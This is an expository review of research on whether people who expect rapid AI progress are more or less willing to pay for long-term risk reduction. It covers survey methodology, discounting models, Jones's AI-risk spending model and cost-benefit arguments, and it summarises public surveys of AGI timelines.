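# Public expectations of rapid technological change and willingness to pay for long-term risk reduction

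## The question and the methods used to study it

Public expectations of technological change are ordinary people's beliefs about how and when new technology will change the world. Political scientists, psychologists and economists study these beliefs partly because they may affect support for policies that cost money now and reduce risks later. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made this research more pressing because some technology company leaders predict that AI will match human abilities within a decade.

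The claim at issue is that expecting rapid technological change alters how people treat the future. People who expect the world to look very different in twenty years may be more willing to pay now to reduce later risks, because the risks feel close. The same belief could also make them less willing to pay, for instance if later technology seems likely to solve the problem anyway. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to obtain a stated benefit or risk reduction. The payment may be money, a slower rise in living standards, or a longer wait for a useful product.

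Few researchers have tested the claim directly. Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, noted that no study of public opinion had examined whether the timing of a policy's consequences affects support for it. Most of the work since concerns pensions, climate policy and disaster preparation, so anyone studying how people will react to AI has to draw on research in those fields.

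### Date, size and value

The expectation of "rapid change," which people often treat as a single belief, combines at least three separate beliefs about when a technology will arrive, how much it will alter life, and whether the change will be good. For example, an accountant may expect AI to do all of her work by 2030 and still think that most other people's lives will carry on much as before. Her brother may expect nothing of the kind before 2060, but believe that AI will then either end poverty or cause human extinction. A survey that covered only dates would make the accountant appear to expect more change than her brother.

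Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked about some of these beliefs separately in a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, described in the Centre for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*. They asked how likely high-level machine intelligence was within 10, 20 and 50 years, whether respondents supported developing it, and how good or bad its long-run effect on humanity would be. The last question did not separate the size of the effect from its value, so a respondent who chose the middle of the scale might have expected little change, or an enormous change whose gains and losses cancel out. Expected outcome and support for development were closely correlated (0.69), which suggests that beliefs about value could matter a good deal for policy whatever people think about dates.

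Surveys also differ in the level of AI whose arrival respondents are asked to predict. Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI) or high-level machine intelligence, does nearly all economically useful tasks at least as well as people. Zhang and Dafoe's definition required machines to outperform the median human at almost every economically relevant task. They compared their results with an earlier survey of AI researchers that used a stricter definition, under which machines had to be better than all humans at all tasks. Superintelligence is more advanced still, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.

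Transformative AI is defined by its effect rather than its ability. The term refers to AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Some researchers use it more narrowly. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, whose experiment appears in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), used it for AI that causes widespread job loss.

An AI timeline is a person's belief about when a stated level of AI will arrive. Forecasters call timelines "short" or "long", but these terms have no fixed meaning. Helen Toner writes, in an essay cited in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, that before the release of ChatGPT a short timeline meant something like 10 to 20 years. *Broad Timelines* treats a median date of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, about 20 years away, as a good example of a long timeline.

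### Policies that cost now and pay later

A long-term policy imposes costs now to bring benefits, or avoid harm, years or decades later. Jacobs (2008), in *The Politics of When*, calls much the same thing "policy investment" and takes his main examples from pensions. The costs of Social Security, the US public pension system, were set to climb as the population aged, and in 1977 Congress passed what was then the largest peacetime tax increase in American history. The extra tax exceeded 0.4% of GDP a year in the first four years and was supposed to let the system hold benefit levels steady until 2029 without raising contributions again. A second reform in 1983 combined quick tax rises with benefit cuts, and projections then showed the system solvent until 2060.

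Some reforms with distant effects do not fit the definition. Britain's 1986 pension law cut future earnings-related pensions deeply, but the cuts took full effect only in 2010, and people gave up little at the time. Jacobs classes this as delayed redistribution because the law moved a future burden from taxpayers to pensioners instead of spending anything early to reduce it. A respondent who tells a pollster that she favours "pension reform" might have either the British or the American law in mind, and only the American one requires much sacrifice today.

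A safety rule that slows AI development can have the same structure as the American reforms. Suppose a law forbids companies to train a more powerful system until outside testers have examined the current one, and this delays each new system by a year. The public waits longer for whatever the new systems would have brought, perhaps better medicines or cheaper services, in exchange for a lower chance of a serious accident. The rule differs from a pension reform in two ways. Nobody can check afterwards whether it prevented a disaster, since the disaster might never have happened anyway. And how soon the benefit arrives depends on when the respondent expects AI to become dangerous. Someone who expects dangerous systems in two years sees a benefit almost at once, while someone who expects them in fifty years sees a benefit only for the next generation. No authority can settle that date in the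 way actuaries can supply one for a pension shortfall.

Time discounting means giving a benefit less weight because it comes later. A personal time horizon is how far ahead a person gives any weight to outcomes, and temporal distance is how near or far in time an event feels, which may differ from how far away it is. Discounting is easy to confuse with doubt that the benefit will arrive. A voter may reject a reform that pays off in 40 years because she is impatient, or because she suspects that a later government will spend the money on something else. *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* warns that standard survey measures tend to mix attitudes to time with attitudes to risk. It offers a cheaper version of a laboratory method, the convex time budget, in which people divide a sum between an earlier and a later payment.

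The personal time horizon is unrelated to the "time horizon" that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports for AI models. METR's figure is the length of task an AI can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, for example, forecasters predict when a model will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours.

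### Who answers the surveys

A survey can describe the public only if its respondents resemble the public. Researchers build a probability-based panel by drawing people at random from a list that covers most of the population, usually home addresses. An opt-in sample consists of people who volunteer, often after seeing an advertisement or an offer of a small reward. Opt-in samples are much cheaper, and much of the evidence on public opinion about AI comes from them. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, found that only 18% of 112 studies in a database of AI opinion research used probability samples. Another 43% used online samples without quotas or adjustments to make them more representative.

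A survey's margin of error covers only the error from random sampling. For a random sample of 1,000 people, at the 95% confidence level, it is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000), or about 3 percentage points either way. Opt-in samples, which consist of volunteers, have other kinds of error. The Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares three opt-in samples and three probability-based panels with 28 benchmarks from high-quality government data. The average error was 2.6 points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. Among adults under 30, the opt-in error was about 11 points. Probability panels also contain too many politically engaged people, and all three overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points.

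Many of the problems with opt-in samples appear to come from respondents who make little effort to answer truthfully and mostly choose "yes". In Pew's comparison, 8% of opt-in respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, against 1% to 2% on the probability panels. Someone who agrees with everything will agree both that AI is about to transform the world and to pay for safety, so enough of these respondents will create a correlation between the two answers that does not exist among sincere respondents. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three screening methods on a survey of 11,114 adults and found that none reliably solved the problem. Matching names to a voter file made the estimates worse because it removed genuine respondents.

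Researchers have recently begun to dispute whether AI chatbots are filling in surveys. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a team led by Andrew Gordon flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies as probably not human, but around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Gordon works for Prolific, a survey company that paid for the study and built the detector. Sean Westwood, who had shown that chatbots can complete surveys undetected, objects that outsiders cannot check the detector. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), including Gordon, complain that Westwood withheld his code. Human carelessness and fraud look like the larger problem for now, though Gordon would not predict even the next couple of months.

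### What each kind of study can establish

A descriptive survey with a good sample shows how common a belief is. If the researchers also ask about policy, they can calculate whether people who expect early change are more or less willing to pay than others, but this correlation cannot show why. Young people, for example, might both expect AI sooner and favour different policies for unrelated reasons. Or people might come to see the danger as near because they already want strict rules. Statistical adjustment for age, income or party removes only the differences the researchers measured.

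Survey experiments deal with this by randomly giving respondents different information or questions. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, so any difference in their answers beyond chance variation comes from what they read. The experiment measures the effect of that text on answers usually given minutes later. The effect may fade, and it may never change how anyone votes. A volunteer sample is less of a problem here than in a descriptive survey, because the comparison is made within the sample, but respondents who do not read the text move the measured difference towards zero.

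A conjoint experiment is a survey experiment in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. A respondent might see two AI safety laws that differ in the cost to each household, the delay to new products, the year in which protection begins and the agency in charge. From many such choices, researchers can work out how much each feature matters. If one of the features is a price, they can estimate how much people would pay for an earlier start or a larger reduction in risk. The estimates hold for the range of features the researchers included, and for choices in which respondents don't actually pay.

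In a natural experiment, something outside the researchers' control changes the situation of some people but not others, in a way that resembles chance. The political scientist Alex Gazmararian studied parenthood, which may lead people to care more about the future. Parenthood is close to a natural experiment but not quite one, because most people choose when to have children. Marginal Revolution's *Time Preference, Parenthood and Policy Preferences* (2024) describes the method as a matched difference-in-difference, which compares the change in new parents' views with the change over the same period among similar people who had no child. The design supports a causal conclusion if both groups' views would otherwise have moved in parallel.

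### Why the direct link is hard to test

The ideal experiment would randomly assign half the public to believe that human-level AI will arrive in 2030 and the other half to believe that it will arrive in 2060, then ask both what they would give up for safety. Researchers cannot assign beliefs, but they can randomly assign texts meant to change them. Menon and Zhang came close to the ideal in March 2024, when they gave 2,440 US adults either no timeline or a text saying that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The texts barely changed respondents' own estimates of when jobs would be lost, and UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) quotes the pair calling such beliefs "stubborn". Support for policy did not change either, but this is difficult to interpret, because dates may not matter to people or hardly anyone may have accepted the date they were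 given.

A text about AI also tends to convey more than a date. Menon and Zhang's text mentioned experts who predicted the replacement of software engineers, teachers and nurses, which gave readers something about the size of the change and a hint of its value. Comparing the three groups given dates with one another removes most of this problem, but comparing any of them with the group that read no timeline does not.

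Varying the timing of a policy is far easier, because respondents need only accept the premise of the question. In *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, Jacobs and Matthews (2013) describe an experiment in which some Americans read that Social Security would hit a crisis in five years without reform, and others read that it would hit one in 40. But such an experiment measures how people react to a delayed benefit in a world that otherwise stays familiar, and a person who expects the world itself to change may reason differently.

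Survey questions about the other half of the link, willingness to pay, tend to be vague. Nearly three-quarters of American adults support slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk. That figure does not measure how much income or medical progress they would give up to get it. Polling on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody that some propose as a remedy for job losses, has a similar problem. When The Argument, a magazine, discussed its own polling, one participant pointed out that support depends on whether people imagine $15,000 each or $50,000. Some respondents will have no view, yet Dreksler and colleagues found that only 11% of the AI survey questions in their database offered "I don't know" as an answer.

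To measure willingness to pay, a survey question has to specify the amount, who would pay it, for how long, which risk it would reduce, and by how much. Even then, respondents know that nobody will collect the money.

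## Why expecting rapid change could raise or lower willingness to pay

Expecting dangerous AI sooner gives people new reasons both to pay for safety and to refuse. Economists and psychologists have described most of these reasons in detail. Which reasons prevail depends on what people believe and how strongly, so it can't be determined from theory.

### Harm that arrives sooner

A nearer danger threatens more of the people who would pay to prevent it. A 60-year-old has little selfish reason to prevent a disaster in 2076, but if she comes to expect it in 2031, preventing it could save her own life. People who care about their descendants should react less to the change of date, since they already had reason to prevent it in 2076. Growiec and Prettner (2025) show this formally in *The Paradox of Doom*. In their model, a purely selfish person discounts the future by her yearly chance of dying,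 but someone who values every generation of a family equally does not, provided the family stays the same size, because a descendant takes her place.

Time discounting also gives a nearer harm more weight, but how much more depends heavily on the discount rate. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments that puts the average person's rate at about 33% a year, while macroeconomic models typically use around 5%. Moving a harm from 20 years away to 5 roughly doubles its present value at 5% (1.05^15 ≈ 2.1) and multiplies it by about 72 at 33% (1.33^15 ≈ 72). The factor of 72 is probably too high, because people's discount rates tend to fall as delays get longer and measured impatience partly reflects distrust. Even so, the expected date of a harm could matter far more to the public than to a finance ministry.

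### Construal level theory

Construal level theory, from psychology, holds that people think more abstractly about things that are further away in time or space, less likely, or more socially distant. Someone thinking about AI in 2060 might picture "risks to humanity", while the same person thinking about 2028 might picture a hacker using AI to empty her bank account. If so, a shorter timeline makes the harm easier to imagine, and people may pay more to avoid harms they can imagine.

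That last step could fail even if the theory is right. According to the theory, abstract thinking is mostly about why a goal matters, and concrete thinking is mostly about how to reach it. Someone who starts to think about the danger concretely may therefore also start to notice practical flaws in the law meant to prevent it.

A recent large test found little support for the theory. Calderon, Mac Giolla and Ask (2026), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, report on an international project that repeated four earlier experiments, one for each kind of distance, with 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions. Temporal distance made people's thinking more abstract by 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study. A random person thinking about the distant event would give a more abstract answer than a random person thinking about the near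 one about 74% of the time if the difference were 0.92, but only 52% of the time if it were 0.08. The effects of spatial distance and likelihood were smaller still. Social distance had the opposite effect to the one predicted, but this disappeared when the team adjusted for how positive the answer options sounded.

Defenders of the theory object that many participants were inattentive and that some of the materials were confusing or badly translated. They also report a new replication in which temporal distance did have an effect. But vividness is unlikely to explain big differences in willingness to pay unless the true effect is several times larger than the project found.

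### Growth and the Ramsey rule

Expecting fast economic growth is a reason to pay less, at least when the later benefit is money. Governments and economists often derive discount rates from the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the discount rate, ρ is pure time preference (impatience), g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With θ = 2, a person whose consumption doubles gets a quarter as much benefit from an extra dollar as before. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance for British officials, sets ρ at 1.5%, θ at 1 and g at 2%, which gives a discount rate of 3.5%.

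Suppose that time preference is 1% and θ is 2. With 2% growth, the discount rate is 1% + 2 × 2% = 5%, and with continuous compounding, $100 in 20 years is worth 100 × e^(−0.05 × 20), or about $37, today. If a person comes to expect 10% growth because of AI, the rate rises to 1% + 2 × 10% = 21%, and the same $100 is worth 100 × e^(−0.21 × 20), or about $1.50. Twenty years of 10% growth would make people about seven times richer, so an extra $100 would matter much less to them than it does now. Someone who expects such a boom has good reason to refuse a policy that costs $10 now and pays $100 in 20 years, while someone who expects ordinary growth should accept it.

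The discount rate depends on the expected consumption growth of whoever receives the benefit. An accountant who expects AI to do all of her work by 2030 may expect the country to get richer while she gets poorer. If she expects her own consumption to shrink by 2% a year, her discount rate is 1% − 4% = −3%, and $100 in 20 years is worth $182 to her now. She should be keen on any policy that pays her later, such as a better pension.

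### Why preventing deaths is different

An extra dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one, but an extra year of life does not. HM Treasury therefore ignores growth when discounting effects on health and life, and uses a rate of 1.5%. Under its rules, a life-saving benefit in 20 years is worth 74% as much as the same benefit today, compared with 50% for an ordinary benefit. In the example above, leaving out growth reduces the discount rate to 1%. Preventing a death in 20 years is then worth 82% as much as preventing one today, whether the economy grows at 2% or at 10%. A person who starts to expect an AI boom should become less willing to pay for a future railway, but about as willing as before to pay for protection against a deadly accident.

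The data support this exemption less clearly than theory does. If θ is 2, a 10% rise in income should raise the amount people would pay for a safer life by a little over 20%. Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* cites estimates closer to 5% or 10%, which imply a θ of only 0.3 to 0.8. But if θ is that low, growth also reduces the present value of future money by less. At θ = 0.5 and 10% growth, the $100 in 20 years is worth about $30 today instead of $1.50.

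In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend abolishing the separate discount rate for health. Officials would instead express health benefits in money, let their value rise over time and discount them like everything else. If the value rises by 2% a year, the change makes no material difference under the current rules. Freeman and Groom also want new research on how fast the value of health rises with income.

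### The chance that the world ends anyway

People who die in a catastrophe cannot enjoy benefits that would have come later. If humanity has a chance M of going extinct each year, it survives t years with probability (1 − M)^t, which is close to e^(−Mt) when M is small. The yearly chance of extinction therefore works like an addition to the discount rate. With M = 2%, the rate in the first Ramsey example rises from 5% to 7%, and the present value of $100 received in 20 years falls from $37 to $25. People's behaviour depends on the chance they believe in, even if that belief is wrong.

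Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater danger of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it, because fear of extinction makes people less patient and so less willing to invest in the future, including in prevention. They allow an exception for people who believe that a particular measure will reduce the risk, who can support it and become less afraid at the same time.

Most of the policies at issue here are meant to reduce the risk itself, so how much a pessimist should pay for one depends on how much of the risk it removes. Suppose that time preference is 1% and living standards stay constant. The future is then worth 1 ÷ (0.01 + M) years of life at today's standard, where M is the yearly risk. If the yearly risk is 1%, the future is worth 50 years, and eliminating the risk raises that to 100, a gain of 50. If the yearly risk is 5%, the future is worth only 17 years, and eliminating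 the risk adds 83. But a policy that lowers the risk from 5% to 4% adds little more than 3 years. Pessimists should therefore pay more than optimists to eliminate the risk, but much less for a small reduction.

The prospect of a catastrophe with many survivors, such as a war or a pandemic, is a reason to save, because people would be poorer afterwards and an extra dollar would be worth more to them. Researchers have looked for this response in household saving under fear of war. Freeman and Groom apply the same logic to public projects. They recommend a 3% discount rate for ordinary projects but 1.5% for those whose benefits come mainly in disasters, such as pandemic preparation. A benefit of £100 in 20 years would be worth £55 today at the ordinary rate and £74 at the lower one.

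### Technical fixes and late action

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) mentions an argument that faster technological progress can reduce the risk of extinction by bringing safety sooner. People who believe this may prefer to wait because they expect the same protection to cost less later. If the price of a safeguard halves every two years, a government that waits four years pays a quarter as much. But if the danger is 2% a year, the public faces a total risk of about 8% during the wait. Waiting is especially risky with AI, because the systems that might solve the problem may also cause it.

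A very short timeline can also make people think it is too late to act. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 18 months may doubt that a legislature can pass and enforce a law by then, and she would pay nothing for one that came too late. Willingness to pay could be low among people who expect dangerous AI in 2100, high among those who expect it in 2035, and low again among those who expect it next year. A researcher who fits a straight line through such answers might find no relationship.

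### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, combines several of these considerations in one model. It describes a typical person who lives through a dangerous period of T years. At the end of it, AI either kills everybody or does not. During the period she divides her income y between consumption c and safety spending x, and she chooses x to maximise

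u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

where u(c) is the benefit she gets from consumption, δ(x) is the probability of extinction given the spending, V is the value of the rest of her life if she survives, and β discounts it. She should increase x until one more dollar of lost consumption costs her as much as the extra chance of survival is worth.

Spending has diminishing returns in the model, and some of the risk is beyond its reach. When spending is small, a simple approximation gives the best share of income to spend on safety, s:

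s ≈ φ × δ₀ × v − 1 ÷ (ξ × T)

The first term, φ × δ₀ × v, is what the person would pay to remove all of the removable risk. In Jones's baseline, the risk without any spending (δ₀) is 1%, and spending could remove half of it (φ = 0.5). US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption. The person in the model is 40 and will have ten fewer years left to live when the danger arrives. After accounting for this and some discounting, the value of her remaining life (v) is about 120 years of consumption, so the term is 0.5 × 0.01 × 120 = 0.6, or 60% of a year's income.

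The second term, 1 ÷ (ξ × T), accounts for how effectively spending reduces risk. Jones assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk (ξ = 0.5) and that the dangerous period lasts ten years, so the term is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 10) = 0.2. Subtracting it leaves 0.4, or 40% of GDP. That is far too large for the approximation to be valid, and the exact solution is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. With a risk of 0.5%, the approximation gives 10% and the exact solution 8.3%. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

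Optimal spending is zero when even the first dollar buys too little safety, which happens when the product of ξ, T and the 0.6 is less than 1. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were only a fifth as effective, or could remove only a fifth as much of the risk, the product would be 0.6 and the person should spend nothing. The same is true if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in about a third of the simulations. These figures give no weight to future generations. Adding one future generation the size of the present one raises baseline optimal spending to 29.5% of GDP.

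These results look too high for the inputs. In the baseline, people spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 1.58 years' GDP, and the risk falls from 1% to 0.67%. A third of a percentage point of 120 years' consumption is 0.4 years' consumption, so they pay about four times what the extra safety is worth to them. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units, because the equation includes the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Including all ten years of cost has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so a 1% risk gives the result that Jones reports for 0.1%, which is to spend nothing. The 8.3% spending rate he reports would require a risk of 5%, and the 15.8% rate would require a risk of 10%.

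In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The case for very large spending therefore holds for people who share those estimates, but not at the 1% that Jones presents as conservative, unless spending reduces the risk more than he assumes.

The best yearly share to spend is higher when the danger is closer, both in Jones's model and in the corrected one. Jones finds that it rises from 10.2% when the danger is 20 years away to 16.9% when it is five years away. With the correction and a 5% risk, it rises more steeply, from about 1.5% to 17%. A 40-year-old has more of her life left to protect if the danger comes at 45 than if it comes at 60, and she has fewer years to pay.

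Jones's model takes the arrival of AI as given, so safety spending never delays it. Lashkari points out that most actual proposals for reducing the risk would also affect AI development, and any delay would postpone the great benefits some people expect from AI. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asked what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for growth of 10% a year. The answer is 33% if θ = 1, but 2% or less if θ is 2 or 3, because extra consumption then loses its value much faster. But if AI also halved death rates, even people with θ = 3 should accept a risk of about 25%, since cancer or heart disease might otherwise kill them. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer therefore has a strong reason to oppose a law that delays AI, but not to oppose a tax that funds safety research.

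### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments can justify much more catastrophe prevention without counting the people who might live in the future. Many other arguments for prevention rely on the enormous number of those people. The paper starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these make about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, so an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

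The two philosophers estimate that a package of measures including vaccine development, monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and they assume it would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. That would save at least 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses. Discounting at 7% for ten years reduces this to $646 billion. Since about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, the benefit to them alone is about $517 billion, still well above the cost. Under less cautious assumptions, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

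The argument depends on the package lowering risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by claiming that, in a large set of imagined worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. Jones is much more pessimistic about what money can achieve. Gilson (2026) puts 1% of US GDP at a little over $310 billion, so $400 billion is about 1.3% of a year's GDP. In Jones's baseline, that sum would lower the risk from AI by about 0.0045 percentage points, less than a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley assume for their package. Shulman and Thornley are probably right that the first measures would be cheap and effective, because governments have spent so little, but nobody has measured the effect of safety spending on the risk of a global catastrophe.

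The argument also depends on when people expect dangerous AI. Shulman and Thornley spread the century's risk evenly over ten decades, though they acknowledge that the most dangerous years for AI may come later. A person who expects no dangerous AI before 2050 should remove most of the AI risk from the coming decade, which reduces the package's benefit. If they expect it by 2030, they should move much of the century's AI risk into this decade, which makes the package look like very good value for money.

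Even a policy that benefits nearly everybody may lack support. Shulman and Thornley describe preventing catastrophes as a collective action problem, because someone who campaigns for it bears much of the burden but gets only a small share of the benefit. This should reduce donations and activism more than the amount people say in a survey that they would pay through a universal tax. Their argument also leaves out measures that do little for people alive today, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. Paying for those would require some concern for future generations, though not much, since an average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion.

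Governments also spend less than these calculations recommend. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper, looks at American spending on defence against asteroids, which could also kill everybody. The US has spent at most about $3 billion on this since 2015. Chevalier guesses that the spending halved the risk, and calculates that the government acted as if an American life were worth about $0.75 million, a tenth of Jones's figure. Yet only 9% of Americans in a 2023 Pew survey thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Chevalier suggests that people may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Each country may also be waiting for others to pay. Low public spending is therefore weak evidence about what individuals would pay.

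### How to tell the channels apart

Strong upward and downward effects may cancel out in the overall correlation between timelines and willingness to pay. But each channel implies a more specific pattern that researchers could look for.

| Channel | Effect on willingness to pay | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The harm falls on people now alive | Raises it | An earlier date matters most to older people without children |
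| People discount a nearer harm less | Raises it | People who are impatient about money react more to a change of date than patient people do |
| A nearer harm feels more real | Raises it | People who read an earlier date describe the harm more concretely, and those who do so offer more |
| Future people will be richer | Lowers it | People who expect fast growth offer less for later income, but not for later lives saved |
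| The world may end anyway | Lowers it | People who fear extinction save less for old age and offer little for small reductions in risk, but a lot for a complete cure |
| Technology may solve the problem | Lowers it | People offer less after reading about a promising fix, though they still think the danger is serious |
| It is too late to act | Lowers it | Offers rise as the expected date gets closer, then drop among people who think no policy could work in time |
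| Delay postpones large benefits | Lowers it | People who expect AI to cure diseases reject delays but accept taxes for safety research |

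## Surveys of when people expect human-level AI

Most of the channels in this table depend on when people expect advanced AI to arrive, and survey results on this vary widely. In one American survey, about half of respondents expected AI to match skilled experts within two years. In a Swedish survey, more than 70% thought that AI would never do all jobs as well as people. Much of the difference seems to come from the wording of the questions. A researcher who uses a poor question to sort people into "early" and "late" groups may end up comparing the willingness to pay of groups whose expectations barely differ.

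### The main surveys

The median respondent in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey for the Centre for the Governance of AI put the chance of high-level machine intelligence at 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. The 2028 figure means that half of respondents gave a probability of 54% or more, not that 54% of Americans expected the technology by then. The middle half of the answers for that year ran from 30% to 70%. Some of the answers near 50% probably came from people who had no idea and chose the midpoint.

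In mid-2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Americans gave very early dates for advanced AI. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports on the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, whose 2023 supplement covered 1,099 US adults between May and July. The researchers recruited them from commercial online panels, balanced the sample to match the census, and removed anyone who failed an attention check. Respondents guessed "how many years from now" each kind of AI would exist, or answered that it already existed or never would. Excluding people who said "never", the median guess was two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence.

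Those three medians are hard to reconcile, since AGI is another name for human-level AI and superintelligence should take longer. The survey's opening definitions covered robots and large language models but none of these three terms, so many respondents may not have known what "AGI" meant.

A survey of 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025 used much fuller definitions and produced similar dates. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, includes the descriptions that respondents read. Expert-level AI was described as able to pursue complex goals independently and match skilled professionals at many kinds of work, including medicine,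 law and corporate strategy. Superhuman AI was described as far surpassing the best people at virtually all mental tasks.

The descriptions also named companies trying to build such systems, and respondents read that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only months or weeks. This may have made both kinds of AI seem closer, although respondents still expected a gap of about three years between them.

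The typical survey respondent in 2023 expected AGI in about two years, and the typical respondent in 2025 expected expert-level AI in about two years. If people had a particular year in mind, the expected wait should have been shorter in 2025. The two questions differed, but many people seem to say "two years" when they mean "very soon".

The Swedish survey has the clearest random sample. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, invited 4,046 randomly chosen adults between June and October 2024, first online and then on paper, and 1,026 (25.4%) took part. Respondents first said whether AI would bring about "computers or robots that can perform all types of jobs as well as humans". Only the 28.4% who said yes went on to choose a date.

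Swedes disagreed much more about whether this development would happen than about when. About 23% of all respondents expected it within 20 years and only 5% expected it later, so about four-fifths of the Swedes who expected it at all expected it within 20 years. The paper's abstract, however, gives the impression that Swedes place it more than 20 years away.

YouGov (2026) polled 1,099 adult US citizens from its opt-in panel between 31 March and 2 April 2026. Asked how likely it was that AI would "eventually become more intelligent than people", 10% said it already was, 20% thought it very likely and 24% somewhat likely. Another 27% thought it not very likely or not likely at all, and 19% were not sure. The question did not specify a date, but YouGov also asked respondents to compare AI with professionals at 22 kinds of work, now and in a decade.

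In its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute regularly puts the same questions to AI experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) and members of the public. In April and May 2026, the median member of the public expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks in 2037. The experts' median was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2028. The institute's summary of the results gives AGI dates for the experts and superforecasters, but not for the public.

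Pollsters seem to have concentrated on the dangers of AI and the pace of its development in the second half of 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, covers fears for human survival and opinions on how fast companies should develop AI. The newest figures on when people expect human-level AI therefore appear to be from the spring. Expectations may have changed since then, especially given the warnings about rogue AI agents that preceded Quinnipiac's poll.

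| Survey | Date and sample | What respondents predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 2018, 2,000 US adults | How likely machines are to beat the median human at almost every economically relevant task | Median 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038, 88% by 2068 |
| Anthis and colleagues (AIMS) | May–July 2023, 1,099 US adults | Number of years until AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence | Medians of 2, 5 and 5 years, leaving out "never" |
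| Fors Connolly and colleagues | June–October 2024, 1,026 Swedish adults | Whether, and then when, computers or robots will do all types of jobs as well as people | 13% within 10 years, 10% in 11–20 years, 5% later, 72% never |
| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025, 2,000 US adults | When companies will develop expert-level and superhuman AI | 49% expect expert-level AI within 2 years, 49% superhuman AI within 5 |
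| YouGov | March–April 2026, 1,099 US adult citizens | Whether AI will eventually be more intelligent than people | 10% already, 44% very or somewhat likely, 27% unlikely, 19% not sure |
| Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP) | April–May 2026, members of the public | When AI will succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks | Median 2037 |

### What counts as human-level AI

"All types of jobs" is a demanding standard. It includes plumbers, nurses and priests, and a person could expect AI to become more intelligent than any human and still doubt that it will do all of their work. The Swedish answers suggest that some people reasoned this way, since more expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than AI that could do every job (28.4%). A machine that could escape human control could presumably do most office work, so people who expected the first but not the second were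 probably thinking of physical or personal jobs. Fors Connolly and colleagues acknowledge that their wording may have made respondents more sceptical.

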